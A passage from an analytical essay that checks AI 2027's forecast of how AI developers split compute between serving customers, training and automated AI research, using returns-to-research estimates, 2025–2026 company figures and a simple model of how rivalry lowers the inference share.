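For the first factor, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

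The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated it. Because Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

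Their model connects this threshold to the compute split. If a more capable AI researcher counts as several weaker ones, the response of research to capability is γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, using Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates of the training-inference trade-off. Even if γ is 0.3, S must be at least 51% to reach the threshold. In AI 2027's late-2027 split, running AI researchers takes 15% of the compute used for them and their experiments, so each point of capability would add only 2 to 4% to research (own arithmetic).

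On these numbers, AI 2027's company couldn't sustain its acceleration just by having better AI researchers. But the formula leaves out better choice of experiments, which AI 2027 depends on most. It also assumes that the true elasticities can be inferred from spending shares, and there are no public data on S at any developer. Two of the paper's authors write in an informal note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

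### The forecast so far

The biggest changes in the forecast are due in 2027, so only its first three columns can be compared with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that compute had grown mostly on pace, but AI had sped up AI research less than predicted. The group's best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

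AI 2027's forecast of the inference share was too low for OpenAI and about right for Anthropic. AI 2027 predicted that 30% of compute would go to inference in 2025, when OpenAI spent 35 to 52% of its compute budget on it. The forecast for 2026 was 28%, and Anthropic's share in the first half of that year was at most 34%, including free users. Anthropic's share fell, as predicted, but eighteen months of data from one company is weak evidence for the predicted cause.

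AI 2027's split between training and experiments looks wrong even for 2024. It gives training runs 62% of the compute that doesn't serve customers or monitor AIs (own arithmetic), whereas Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs at about 10% of its research and development compute spending. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since Denain and Wu exclude training runs for models that OpenAI never released. But if experiments already took a large part of the compute in 2024, the forecast rise in their share from 4% to 35% overstates the change.

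Developers have reported rapid growth in the compute used by AI researchers, but not the amount. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announcement said that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been at most 1% at the start, but it could now be well below or well above the 4% of all compute that AI 2027 forecasts for 2026.

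By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. This spending was near zero in February and about $150 a day in June, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures only how long its agents ran, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as research output. Running time is a poor measure of research. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

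### Whether the shift would outlast full automation

The rule for the best inference share is 1 ÷ (1 + c + r), where r measures how strongly research compute raises output per unit of inference. r can be roughly estimated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. After full automation, chips do all the research, so research effort grows in proportion to research compute. If the return on research effort is 1 and c is also 1, then r is 1 and the best inference share is 33%.

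They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year in every case, r would range from 0.4 to 2.1, and the best inference share would fall from 42% to 24% as r rose. AI 2027's 13% would be best only if c and r added up to 6.7 (own derivation, ignoring the delay before research has an effect). If the only goal were to maximise output, an s this low would therefore require much higher returns than these.

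Returns could also fall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the remaining improvements are much harder to reach, r falls and chips should move back to production. The best share for research declines only if each further one percent increase in research brings a smaller percentage gain. It isn't enough for each new idea to take more work than the last, because the stock of chips grows too.

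Faster research would reach any limit sooner. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 10,000-fold improvement, which is GATE's limit for software, takes about eight years. At 50 times that speed, it takes two months (own arithmetic). AI 2027 has algorithms approaching the "limits of intelligence" by the end of 2027, so on its assumptions the period of very low s might end soon after the forecast ends.

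How long research stays useful also depends on what it improves. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Once more training no longer improves output, research that makes training more efficient loses its value too. Research that makes AI cheaper to run, or able to do new tasks, could stay useful for longer. If c fell to zero but r stayed at 1, the best inference share would be 50%.

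Rivalry can push the inference share lower than output alone would justify. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic treats "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, so some people inside the companies would like to ease the pressure.

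Suppose that customers and investors reward a lead in quality so strongly that, to a developer, one percent more output per unit of inference is worth as much as m percent more inference. The developer's best inference share is then

s = 1 ÷ (1 + m × (c + r))

If c and r are both 1, s is 33% when m is 1 and 14% when m is 3. The 14% share is close to AI 2027's figure. If every developer chooses 14%, none gains a lead, and together they produce 29% less than they would at 33% (own derivation). An agreement to slow research could then increase both output and safety, at least until the reduction in research began to have an effect.

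But rivalry only multiplies the returns to training and research. If c and r both fall to zero, the best inference share is 100% no matter how large m is, because a developer can no longer get ahead by improving its models. Rivals would then have to compete in other ways, such as buying more chips.
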